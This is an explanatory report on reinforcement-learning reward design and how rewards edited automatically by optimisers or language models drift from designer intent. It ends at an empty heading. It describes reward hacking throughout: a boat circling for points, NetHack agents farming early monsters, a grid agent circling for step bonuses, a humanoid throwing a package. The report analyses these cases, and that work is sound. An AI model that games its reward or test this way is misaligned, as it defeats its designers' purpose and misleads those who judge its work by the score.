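# How automatically edited reward functions drift from what their designers intended

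## Rewards, designer intent and what counts as drift

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical scores for its behaviour, and adjusts itself to increase its total score. The reward function is the rule that produces these scores. Engineers have mostly written reward functions by hand, but an optimiser or a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) can now write one and revise it repeatedly based on training results, without anyone reading the intermediate versions. After enough revisions, the reward may favour behaviour that its designer never wanted. We need some terms to describe when this has happened and how severe it is.

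### Reward, return and policy

At each step the agent is in a state (the situation it faces: positions, speeds, what its gripper holds) and takes an action. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. One attempt leaves a trajectory, the record of states and actions from start to finish, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

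Here τ is the trajectory, r₀ is the reward at the first step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a home robot that learns to put away a mug, with positive rewards for getting it nearer the sink and negative ones for breaking it. If the only reward were 10 for reaching the sink and the discount factor γ were 0.9, a robot that arrived on the third step would earn 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, while one that arrived on the tenth would earn 3.9. The discount therefore favors speed, even though nobody specified it in the reward.

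A reward function, together with its discount, ranks every possible trajectory from best to worst before any agent has learned anything. The designer has a ranking too, and it offers one way to define "designer intent" precisely. It reflects the behaviour the designer wants, including requirements that were never written down. Knox considers a reward function perfectly aligned when it ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, as the human does (*How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, lecture slides).

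A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still rank gambles between them wrongly. Suppose a self-driving car receives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The outcomes are in the right order, but a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth has an average return of 4. That is higher than the return for staying parked, even though hardly anyone would ride in a car that crashes on one trip in ten.

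### Why designers settle for proxies

The obvious way to avoid trouble is to use a sparse reward that gives 1 for the finished task and 0 for everything else. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes sparse rewards as easy to understand and implement but less common in practice, because current algorithms struggle to learn from signals that arrive so rarely. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and until an attempt happens to succeed, every attempt earns the same reward, so the learning algorithm has no basis for making some actions more likely than others. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that the agent cannot update and continues to act at random, possibly for a very long time.

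Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, put numbers on this with DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. After 3,000 attempts on the sparse reward alone, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time. With extra rewards for intermediate progress, which a language model wrote and then revised after short trial runs, they reached 97.6%. (The trial runs added up to half as many attempts again, though the paper's control experiments suggest that extra training does not explain the jump.)

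Adding intermediate rewards like these is called reward shaping, and it produces a dense reward. Some standard test tasks offer both sparse and dense rewards. In the Farama Foundation's *Push*, where a simulated robot arm slides a block across a table, the sparse reward is −1 at every step until the block is within 5 cm of its target and 0 once it is there. The dense reward is minus the block's distance from the target, so it increases as the block gets closer.

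But the dense score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer cares about. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, shows how much the two can differ. A player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface, which happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. Dharna and colleagues recount that many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there indefinitely.

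Designers use proxies partly because rewards are sparse, but also because often nobody can write down the real objective. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute the difficulty of reward design partly to users having only an implicit understanding of the task. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly. There is also a theorem that hardly any proxy is safe from exploitation in principle.

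### The boat that circled for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which the player is supposed to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets laid out beside the course, not for progress along it, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

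Accounts differ on where the reward came from. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points as a shaping reward for hitting blocks along the track. In OpenAI's first-hand account, they were the game's own score, so the team's mistake was to adopt an existing score without checking what maximised it, not to design a bad shaping reward. Dharna and colleagues add that the environment was also at fault. The same reward would probably not have produced the endless circling if there had been no lagoon or if the targets had stood elsewhere, so whether a reward is sound also depends on the environment.

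The boat also helps separate three ideas that people confuse. The first, reward misspecification, is a mismatch between the reward function and designer intent. It is a property of the reward function, so it exists even if no one trains an agent. Knox reports a check on nine published reward functions for autonomous driving that needed no agent. It compared two imagined trips, one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash the higher return. For example, if a function gives +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a collision, a car that completes four good stretches and then crashes gets +3, while a parked car gets 0.

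Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective but defeats its purpose. It requires both a misspecified task and an agent good enough to find the loophole, a way to earn high return without doing what the designer intended. Krakovna and colleagues stress that the learning algorithm is not at fault in such cases, because it did its job. They also point out that a weaker algorithm might miss the loophole and end up closer to the intended behaviour. A reward that looks fine in a quick training run can therefore fail with a better learner or a longer run.

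An agent can also do badly because it has failed to learn. The DoorKey agents had a good reward but succeeded only 2.3% of the time. They did badly by both the reward's standard and the designer's, whereas the boat did badly only by the designer's. Wang and colleagues turn this difference into a rough automatic test. If the average reward is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeed, their system warns that the agent may be accumulating intermediate rewards without finishing the task. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak to guide the agent. They call the first rule a heuristic and say that it doesn't prove reward hacking. It also needs a trustworthy measure of success, which many tasks lack.

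### Schemas, edits and drift

For a reward with visible parts, consider a robot arm that has to push a box to a goal. Farama Foundation's *Pusher* is nearly this task, with a cylinder in place of the box, and its reward at each step has three components:

reward = −1 × (distance from box to goal) − 0.5 × (distance from fingertip to box) − 0.1 × (effort)

Effort is the squared size of the commands sent to the joints. The first component rewards the task itself, the second rewards a step toward it (the arm must be near an object to push it), and the third discourages violent movement. The reward schema consists of the components, their weights, the variables they use and any conditions attached to them, such as "give no reward unless both hands touch the box". A reward edit is a change to the schema, which can be a new weight, a new formula, or a component added or removed.

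*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known system in which a language model writes and revises reward code. One of its worked examples, in which a robot hand has to rotate an object, contains all of these except a removal. The model raised a constant in the rotation component from 20 to 30, replaced the formula of the distance component, and added a penalty on spinning speed. Judging by the printed code, the second edit fixed a mistake, since the first version rewarded the hand for keeping its fingertips away from the object. The new penalty looks like another mistake, because it is largest when the object spins just above a threshold speed and fades towards zero as the object spins faster.

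Drift is a growing gap, over successive edits, between the behaviour a reward favours and designer intent. Go back to the box, and say that it is full of crockery, a fact nobody wrote down. The arm can push it gently, or give it one hard shove and let it slide to the goal. With invented but plausible totals for an attempt (box distance 20, fingertip distance 10 and effort 40 for the push; 12, 18 and 120 for the shove), the undiscounted returns depend on the effort weight like this:

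| Effort weight | Gentle push | Hard shove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −29 | −33 |
| 0.05 | −27 | −27 |
| 0.02 | −25.8 | −23.4 |

After two small cuts to the weight on the effort component, the arm now gets a higher reward for breaking plates than for keeping them intact. The component was there to restrain the arm's commands, but it also happened to protect the plates, and the person or program that lowered the weight had no way of knowing that.

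Doubling all three weights, on the other hand, would change every line of the schema but not the ranking, so the amount of code that changes is a poor guide to drift. The CoastRunners score was misspecified from the first day, but it didn't drift, because nobody edited it. If a designer decides that speed matters more than crockery and edits the reward to match, that isn't drift either, because the intent and the reward have changed together.

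This report uses "reward schema" and "schema drift" as descriptive labels, and searching the literature for them will turn up little. Researchers mostly write about alignment or misalignment, either of the reward or with the instruction. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses "human-aligned reward function", *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* uses "reward alignment", and *RDA* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) refers to "misaligned rewards" and "instruction-aligned" policies. Most of these terms describe a reward at one moment, while drift refers to the direction in which it changes over time.

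### The inner loop and the outer loop

Automatic reward editing uses two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed reward. The outer loop scores each trained policy with a fitness function, keeps the reward that produced the highest-scoring policy, and edits it to create new versions for the next round of training.

People have long done the same by hand. Knox describes the manual process in four steps: design a candidate reward, pick a learning algorithm, train a policy, and if the policy isn't right, change the reward and repeat. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by this kind of trial and error. Automation replaces the judgement in the fourth step. A person who sees a robot hurl a box across the room knows immediately that something is wrong, even if no specification forbids it. But a fitness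 function that measures only whether the box ends up within 5 cm of the goal gives the push and the shove the same score. If the shove gets there more reliably before time runs out, the outer loop will keep the lower effort weight.

Lee and colleagues observed a similar case. Their task required a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. When trained with rewards from Eureka, which revised its code using numerical training statistics, the humanoid threw the package to the target. Their own system, Reward Design Agent (RDA), uses a vision-language model (which processes images or video along with text) to assess the resulting behaviour and choose between rewards. RDA reached full success early in the search, but its alignment score was only 0.30 because the robot was leaning on the package with its torso. Further rounds of editing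 raised the alignment score to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

So repeated editing can also bring a reward closer to what its designer intended, depending largely on what the outer loop selects for. The alignment figures deserve some caution because they are also a proxy, although a better one than counting delivered packages. Another language model, GPT-4.1, produced the ratings by comparing videos with the instruction, and it comes from the same company as the model that steered RDA's search.

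### Three things that can drift

With both loops in place, the reward code, the score used to select it, and the written task description can each drift from what the designer intended.

The crockery case is an example of drift in the code, but the fitness function can drift too. Suppose that few candidate rewards get the box within 5 cm of its target, and someone relaxes the test to 10 cm to give the search more successes to work with. The reward code may then follow the fitness function faithfully, and every chart will show improvement, but the boxes will land further from where the designer wanted them. Comparing the reward with the fitness function catches drift in the code if the fitness function is sound, but it can't reveal that the fitness function itself has changed.

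The description is the easiest of the three to overlook because it looks like a fixed input. In their formal statement of the reward design problem, Lee and colleagues keep instruction, reward and score apart and treat the score as fixed. In practice, RDA breaks the instruction into subtasks, and the vision-language model scores each video subtask by subtask. The model may also reword the subtasks after every round, so a score of 0.7 in the fourth round may reflect different criteria from a 0.7 in the first.

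In the package task, one subtask asked the humanoid to place both hands on the rear face of the box with firm contact. After the leaning episode, the model reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands and changed the reward code so that forward motion of the box earned no reward unless both hands were touching it. This was a sensible repair, but the paper prints the new wording in two versions, and the shorter one omits the rear face. An agent with its hands on the sides of the box would satisfy that version but fail the original. Lee and colleagues could still measure whether the rewording had helped, because RDA never edits the original instruction and their final evaluation used it.

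## How optimisers and language models edit rewards

An outer loop needs a set of rewards to search through and a score for comparing them. Engineers have built such loops using exhaustive search, evolutionary algorithms, calculus and, more recently, language models. These methods differ a lot, but nearly all of them address the same problem, which three researchers posed in 2009 while thinking about animals.

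### The reward design problem

Evolution favours animals that leave offspring, but animals also find eating, drinking and exploring rewarding. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a question about design. Suppose a designer has an agent with a given way of learning, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole life. Which reward should the agent get? The optimal reward r* is the candidate with the highest average fitness:

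r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)], where h is the history of the agent's life when it learns from r

The agent learns only from the reward r, and the fitness function F scores only what the agent does. The optimal reward depends partly on how the agent learns, so two agents in the same world can have different optimal rewards. The candidates normally include rewarding the agent for fitness itself, so the optimal reward can't do worse than that, and in the experiments it did much better.

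The first test takes place on a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. A meal keeps hunger away for one step, and fitness counts those steps. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at every step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each consisting of four numbers, on agents that lived for 75,000 steps. This one won:

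| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. It penalises thirst by 0.04 per step, although F ignores thirst. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward had a penalty of this kind. Only a narrow range of penalties helped, though, and some rewards favoured quenched thirst so strongly that the agent drank a lot and ate too little.

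The bottom row looks wrong because it rewards a meal twice as much if the agent is thirsty straight afterwards. This is probably an accident. An agent can be fed and thirsty only when thirst happens to return just as it eats, so that number barely affects fitness. Selection corrects only the parts of a reward that affect fitness, so the search had almost no evidence for correcting this one.

### Why the best reward can differ from the objective

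A later experiment shows a much larger departure. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor, and the bird cannot see it until it is standing on it. The bird plans its route with a model of the world that it learns as it goes. But the model assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant, so the bird has no way to keep track of where it has already looked. These are the average numbers of worms eaten in 10,000 steps:

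| Reward | Worms |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating plus novelty | 408.7 |

The novelty component gives 1 − 1/c for an action that the bird last took in that place c steps ago, so repeating a move after two steps earns 0.5 and after fifty steps 0.98. In the best reward, novelty had a weight of 0.989 and eating had a weight of 0.147. With this reward, the bird eats more than 370 times as many worms as it does when rewarded only for eating, although anyone who saw the weights without the background would conclude that the designer mainly wanted it to explore and regarded worms as a side benefit.

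This departure has to be permanent because, with its faulty model, the best plan the bird can find under the eating-only reward is to get stuck. One well-known class of shaping rewards provably leaves the best policy unchanged. This makes it safe but also means that its influence fades as the agent learns, so it would not help the bird.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that the designer's own objective does badly as a reward because the agent is limited, and that a tailored reward compensates for those limitations. They tested this by varying one limitation at a time. In one version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With no look-ahead, it moved at random whatever the reward. With eight steps, it could always plan a route to the worm, and the designer's objective was the best reward. In between,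 a tailored reward helped considerably, in some cases as much as two extra steps of look-ahead. They conjecture that this holds generally, and that the benefit shrinks to nothing as the limits disappear.

If this is right, a reward that usefully departs from the objective suits one particular learner and may hinder that learner once it improves. The corridor bird ate 0.075 worms per step with the novelty reward, whereas an agent that could remember which corridors it had checked ate 0.115 without it. Giving the second agent the novelty reward would presumably make it explore when it already knew where to go.

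People have the same problem when they tune rewards by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues compared 5,196 rewards for the food-and-water grid and found that changing the learning rate, the discount factor or the algorithm almost completely changed their ranking. They also asked 30 experts to design a reward for the task. 68% overfitted the reward to their own choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% produced one whose best policy didn't do the task. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the second failure to experts rating how good each action is on its own, when the algorithm adds the ratings up. An automatic search avoids that confusion because it evaluates whole policies, but it doesn't prevent overfitting, because it tunes the reward to one learner by design.

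### Evolving weights and programs

Exhaustive search can set four numbers but not many more. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) instead used genetic programming, which keeps a population of small programs, scores them, and creates new ones by altering and recombining old ones. Each program computed a reward from the state, so the search could invent its own formulas. On the same food-and-water grid, the evolved rewards beat the best reward found by exhaustive search. Up to four added variables of pure noise slowed the search only a little. These were early results on a tiny problem. Niekum was already evolving whole schemas, although Ma and colleagues later described the early evolutionary work, including this paper, as tuning parameters within a template.

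In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018), Chiang, Faust and colleagues set out to train a wheeled robot to reach a goal in an office without hitting anything. They wrote six reward components by hand: distance to the goal, collisions, turning, clearance from the nearest obstacle, a penalty for each time step, and a bonus for arriving. A search algorithm chose the weights. It started with random weights, trained an agent on each set, measured how often the agent reached its goal, and used the results to propose better weights. After 1,000 agents and 12 days, the robot scored 0.90 in the training environment, against 0.54 with hand-tuned weights. In three buildings it had never seen, and with more time per attempt, the gap was much smaller, at 89% against 86.5%.

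The winning weights set a penalty of 0.12 for a collision and 0.446 for each time step, so the robot loses less reward by hitting a wall than by taking a fifth of a second longer. For a related task, following a path, the same procedure made the collision penalty equal to that of 970 time steps, though nobody at Google had changed their view of collisions. In the first task, other reward components presumably keep the robot away from walls, since it earns 0.671 per step for every metre of clearance and 16.08 for reaching its goal.

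But the clearance component creates its own problem, at least on paper. A robot that parks one metre from its goal, with the nearest obstacle two metres away, earns −0.446 − 0.333 + 1.342, or about 0.56 a step, which comes to about 280 over a full attempt of 500 steps. If arriving ends the attempt, as is usual in such tasks, parking earns far more than the bonus. The trained robot went to its goal anyway, which is the behaviour the search had selected for. But the search selected a combination of reward and learner, and a learner that explored more thoroughly might have discovered the parking spot.

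Chiang and colleagues also let the search set how close the robot must get to a waypoint to count as reaching it, which most people would want to keep out of the search's control. The fitness function for path following counts the waypoints reached, so a wider radius would raise the score without any improvement in driving, much like relaxing the box test from 5 cm to 10 cm. The radius settled at 37 cm and the robots then completed 98.7% of paths in new buildings, so there's no sign that the search inflated the score this way. Chiang and colleagues credit the adjustable radius with making the task learnable, because the search matched it to what the robot could manage.

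The choice of fitness function can matter more than the search. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar system on four simulated walking and standing tasks. Their search fitted a statistical model to predict the fitness of untried weights, and used it to pick the next ones. On the hardest task, a running humanoid, tuning the reward beat tuning the learning algorithm's settings by 489%. They ran every search twice, once with a simple measure such as distance travelled or height reached, and once with the benchmark's standard return, which is a hand-weighted sum. The scores were mostly comparable, but the videos showed different behaviour. A humanoid selected for standard return jumped up and fell down in a loop, while one selected for height rose steadily to just above a kneeling position, so neither stood up.

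### Following the gradient

Training a thousand agents to choose six numbers is wasteful, because each agent contributes only its final score. Gradient methods use more information. They calculate how a small change in each reward weight would change the agent's behaviour, and how that change in behaviour would affect the designer's objective. The problem has two levels, where w stands for the weights and R_w for the reward they define:

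Outer level: choose w to maximise F(π_w)

Inner level: π_w = the policy that the agent adopts when its reward is R_w

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, solved this for agents that plan a few steps ahead. Such an agent uses R_w to give each available action a score, and then picks an action at random, with higher scores more likely. Calculus can follow each link in that chain, from the weights to the scores to the probability μ(a) of the action a. After every action the system makes one update:

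z ← βz + ∇ log μ(a)

w ← w + α(r·z − λw)

The vector z is a fading record of which weights made the recent actions more likely, and r is the designer's reward at this step. If r is high, those weights go up. The constant β sets how quickly the record fades, α sets how large each update is, and λ keeps the weights from growing without limit.

Suppose the bird is at a fork, has no look-ahead, and receives only a novelty reward with weight 1. Novelty is 0.9 on the right and 0.1 on the left, so the bird has a 69% chance of turning right. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0, finding a worm (r = 1) on the right raises the weight to 1.025, while finding it on the left lowers the weight to 0.945. The reward improves within a single lifetime, so no one has to train a second bird. Sorg and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the weights converge, typically to a local optimum.

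The same idea works for an agent that learns its policy by gradient steps instead of planning. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and J_w(θ) for its expected return under R_w, one step of each loop looks like this:

θ′ = θ + α∇J_w(θ)

w′ = w + β(∂θ′/∂w)ᵀ∇F(θ′)

The first line is ordinary training. The second adjusts each weight according to how much a small change to it during that training step would have improved the new policy's fitness. This version accounts for only one training step, so it can miss later consequences.

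Sorg and colleagues also prove that if the reward has a separate entry for every combination of observation and action, a suitable choice of entries can produce any policy that an arbitrary scoring of actions could produce. This holds even when the agent's model of the world is very poor. They present this as a strength, and it is one for performance. But a reward that can compensate for any defect in the agent has become part of the controller rather than a description of the task, so someone who reads it to find out what the agent is supposed to do may learn very little.

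### Templates and free-form code

Weight searches and gradient methods can adjust only what a person has put in the schema. If the designer forgot to include a component for the robot's grip, changing the weights won't add it. A language model can write the missing component, and the first systems to use language models differed in how much of the reward function the model could write.

Language to Rewards, an early system of this kind, followed a template in two stages, as described by Ma and colleagues, who used it as a baseline. One language model fills in a form that describes the desired motion in ordinary words, and a second turns the description into calls to a fixed set of reward components that a person has written beforehand, with suitable parameters. Text2Reward went further, and *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) classes it with the systems that express rewards as executable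 code. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it relied heavily on templates, worked examples and human feedback.

Eureka dropped the template and the examples. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, Language to Rewards kept up with Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but fell far behind on tasks with robot hands, even though they had built its components from the expert-written rewards where they could. It also trailed Eureka's first round, when both systems had tried the same number of rewards. Ma and colleagues attributed the gap to the template, which allowed too few possible rewards. That is a fair reading, but the template also limited the mistakes that the language model could make. For example, if the person who wrote the components got the distance formula right, the language model could not write it backwards.

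### Eureka's loop, line by line

Ma and colleagues state the problem as it was stated in 2009, except that the task, environment and reward are all written as code or text. The loop can submit a policy to the fitness function F and get a number back, but it cannot inspect how F works.

1. The loop starts with a description of the task in a sentence or so, the source code of the environment with any existing reward removed, a language model (GPT-4 in the 2023 experiments) and F. The source code tells the model which variables exist, such as the position of each fingertip.
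2. The language model writes 16 reward functions independently. Some won't run. If each had a 70% chance of failing, all 16 would fail only about once in 300 rounds, and in practice every first round contained at least one that worked.
3. The system trains a policy on each working reward, and F scores the results.
4. The system takes the best reward of the round and writes a report on it. The report lists the value of every component, and of F, at intervals during training.
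5. The language model receives that reward and the report, with a request to improve on it, and writes 16 more.
6. After five rounds the loop returns the reward with the highest score from any round. Ma and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times per task, so each task involved up to 400 candidates.

The report in step 4 matters because a fitness score alone doesn't show what to fix. If a component hardly changes during training, it may be too small to affect the agent's learning, and the language model can enlarge it. When Ma and colleagues removed the component values and reported only F, the average normalised score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 also produced better rewards than a single round of 32.

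In numbers, the three edits to the hand-rotation reward described earlier look like this. Here d measures how far the object is from its target orientation (0 is perfect), m is the distance in metres from the object to the nearest fingertip, and s is the spinning speed:

| Kind of edit | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New constant | exp(−20d) | exp(−30d) | At d = 0.1, the reward drops from 0.14 to 0.05 |
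| New formula | m | exp(−10m) | At 5 cm, the reward rises from 0.05 to 0.61 |
| New component | None | Penalty of exp(−5(s − 0.5)) when s exceeds 0.5 | The penalty is 0.61 at s = 0.6 and 0.007 at s = 1.5 |

The final version also weights the three components 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, whereas the first added two together without weights. No person decided that the object should spin less or that orientation should count for more than grip; the edits were kept because F went up.

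### What the 2023 result measured

Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. That figure apparently includes ties, because Eureka matched or beat the experts on all 9 tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, which makes 24 of 29, or 83%. The training settings favoured the expert rewards, since other researchers had tuned the settings to suit them. But the scoring favoured Eureka, because Ma and colleagues used the same task score, F, to select Eureka's rewards from hundreds of candidates and to compare them with the experts' rewards.

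The 83% therefore measures how well the loop raises F. It is much weaker evidence that the robots behaved as anyone wanted, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not fully match human intent. In one experiment they replaced the automatic report with written comments from a person who was trying to teach a humanoid to run. They then showed 20 people unconnected with the work videos of this humanoid and of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human feedback, which ran a bit slower and so did worse on F, but had a safer and more stable gait.

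Most of Eureka's rewards also correlated only weakly with the experts'. The correlation was weaker on harder tasks, and in a few cases it was negative even though Eureka's reward performed much better. A check for drift that measured how far a reward had moved from a trusted human version would therefore have flagged some of the best results.

### What newer systems changed

By 2026 Eureka had become the baseline that other systems try to beat. One complaint is that its language model receives only the best reward from the previous round, so after a bad round it builds on a poor reward even when an earlier round produced a better one. Chang and colleagues keep a pool of the five best rewards found so far and draw on it for every new candidate. They also divide the 16 candidates in each round among three sets of instructions, which direct the language model to add unusual new components, make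 cautious repairs to the current best reward, or combine two good rewards. The emphasis shifts from new components in early rounds to repairs and combinations in later ones.

On six standard tasks, with human experts scoring 1, their system averaged 2.49 and their rerun of Eureka averaged 1.46. More than half of the 2.49 comes from a single task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet and the expert reward does very badly. Without that task, the averages are 1.36 and 1.13, so the improvement is much smaller. In the rerun, which used a different language model, Qwen3-Max, Eureka fell below the experts on two of the six tasks, but results varied enough between runs that neither shortfall is certain.

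A second complaint is that Eureka takes a lot of computation, since it trains a policy for every working candidate. Zhao and colleagues work on robots that move through crowds, where training is slow, and they screen candidates in three stages. First they check whether a candidate reward ranks recorded trips in the same order as a few simple rules, which put success ahead of progress and progress ahead of collisions. This takes minutes and requires no training. The candidates that pass go through short training runs, and finally a few rounds of full training. The approach assumes that a reward that does well with a small, briefly trained policy will also do well with a full one. The changes in ranking that Booth and colleagues found are a reason to doubt this, although they varied other aspects of training.

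The results are good by the measures that Zhao and colleagues treat as primary, and rather less good by another. These are the figures for their harder setting, in which the pedestrians' behaviour varies at random:

| Reward | Success | Collisions | Time intruding on people's space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed (CrowdNav++) | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

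EvoNav's robot arrives more often and hits fewer people than the robot with the hand-designed reward, but it spends nearly twice as much of its time in people's way, and almost three times as much in the easier setting. A person walking through the crowd might still prefer the robot with the hand-designed reward. Zhao and colleagues list this intrusion as a secondary measure. It doesn't appear in the first-stage rules or in their description of the simplified reward from which the search starts, and that may well be why EvoNav's robot gets in the way more.

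Other systems change who or what judges behaviour. REvolve, as Chang and colleagues describe it, uses human feedback to rate behaviour on an Elo scale, the system used to rank chess players. The Reward Design Agent from the package task uses a vision-language model to evaluate the videos. Both address the problem of optimising for the wrong score, which a more efficient search cannot fix.

### What each system edits, and who decides

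Every system here leaves a person responsible for something, even if it is only the task description and the fitness function.

| System | What it edits | What selects the edit | Where a person enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, Singh and colleagues | Four reward values | Steps without hunger over a lifetime | Chooses the variables, the range of values and the fitness function |
| Genetic programming, Niekum | Whole reward programs | Same as above | Chooses the variables and the fitness function |
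| AutoRL for navigation, Chiang and colleagues | Weights, and the waypoint radius for path following | Goals or waypoints reached | Writes the components and the fitness function |
| AutoRL for simulated bodies, Faust and colleagues | Weights of the standard reward | Distance, height or standard return | Supplies the template and chooses the measure |
| Gradient ascent, Sorg and colleagues | Weights, after every action | Gradient of the designer's reward | Writes the components and the designer's reward |
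| Language to Rewards | Parameters of fixed components | Fitness function, in the comparison by Ma and colleagues | Writes the components and the description template |
| Text2Reward | Reward code | Results of full policy training | Supplies templates and examples, and gives feedback |
| Eureka, Ma and colleagues | Any part of the reward code | Fitness function | Writes the task description and the fitness function; can add comments or a starting reward |
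| REvolve | Reward code | Elo ratings of behaviour | Gives feedback during the search |
| EvoNav, Zhao and colleagues | Reward code | Ranking rules, then short training, then full training | Supplies the starting reward and the measures |
| R2E, Chang and colleagues | Reward code, drawing on a pool of five | Task score or success rate | Writes the task description and the measure |

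## How one edit creates a loophole

A single line of reward code can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Wang and colleagues had a language model write rewards for DoorKey-8×8, a grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal. One of these rewards added 0.02 for every forward step, presumably to keep the agent moving. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned it plenty of reward, but it reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts.

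### What a forward step is worth

According to Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, an agent that reaches the goal earns a reward that shrinks with time:

goal reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit)

The agent earns nothing if it runs out of steps. The standard limit on the 8×8 grid is 640 steps, and *StructRL* (2026) has a limit of 360 for the 6×6 version, so both limits are ten times the number of squares. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives an example in which a direct 18-step route on the 8×8 grid earns 0.9747. Wang and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that they used the standard limit and goal reward, and that every action is a forward step.

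An agent that finishes on step 40 collects 40 bonuses worth 0.80 in total, or 0.66 after discounting. Discounting also reduces its goal reward from 0.94 to 0.94 × 0.99³⁹ = 0.64, so its return is 1.30. An agent that never finishes collects bonuses until the time limit, for a return close to the 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2.0 it would get by collecting them forever.

| Finishes on step | Forward bonuses | Goal | Return | Return if the bonus were 0.005 |
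|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 1.73 | 0.10 | 1.83 | 0.53 |
| Never | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

With the 0.02 bonus, the agent earns more the later it finishes, and it earns the most if it never finishes. A bonus of 0.005 puts these four outcomes in the right order.

To find the break-even point, imagine the agent one step away from the goal. If it steps onto the goal, it earns the goal reward R and the attempt ends. If it walks off instead, it earns the bonus b on every later step, which is worth γb ÷ (1 − γ) in total. The two are equal when

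b = R × (1 − γ) ÷ γ = 0.94 × 0.01 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.01

So the language model's bonus was about twice the break-even value. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless stream of bonuses is worth about a hundred times a single one, which is easy to overlook because 0.02 looks negligible next to a goal reward of nearly 1. The break-even value also depends on the discount factor, which isn't in the reward code. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 would lower the break-even value to about 0.002, and the 0.005 bonus would become a loophole without anyone editing it.

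Walking in a circle needs turns as well as forward steps. In the tightest circle, the agent turns on every second action, so the endless walk earns only about 1.0 and the break-even bonus rises to about 0.019, just below the actual 0.02. Wider circles need fewer turns and earn more reward. If the code checks only which action the agent chose, the agent doesn't have to turn at all, because an agent that walks into a wall in this environment stays where it is but its action still counts as "forward".

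The calculation shows which policy is best under the reward, but training may not find that policy. An agent that has never reached the goal has nothing to compare the bonus with, so it might walk in circles for 0.005 a step too, at least until it reaches the goal by chance. The success rate alone wouldn't have exposed the loophole, because agents without any bonus rarely succeeded either. Only the combination of a high reward and a 5% success rate suggests that something else is going on.

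### Kinds of harmful edit

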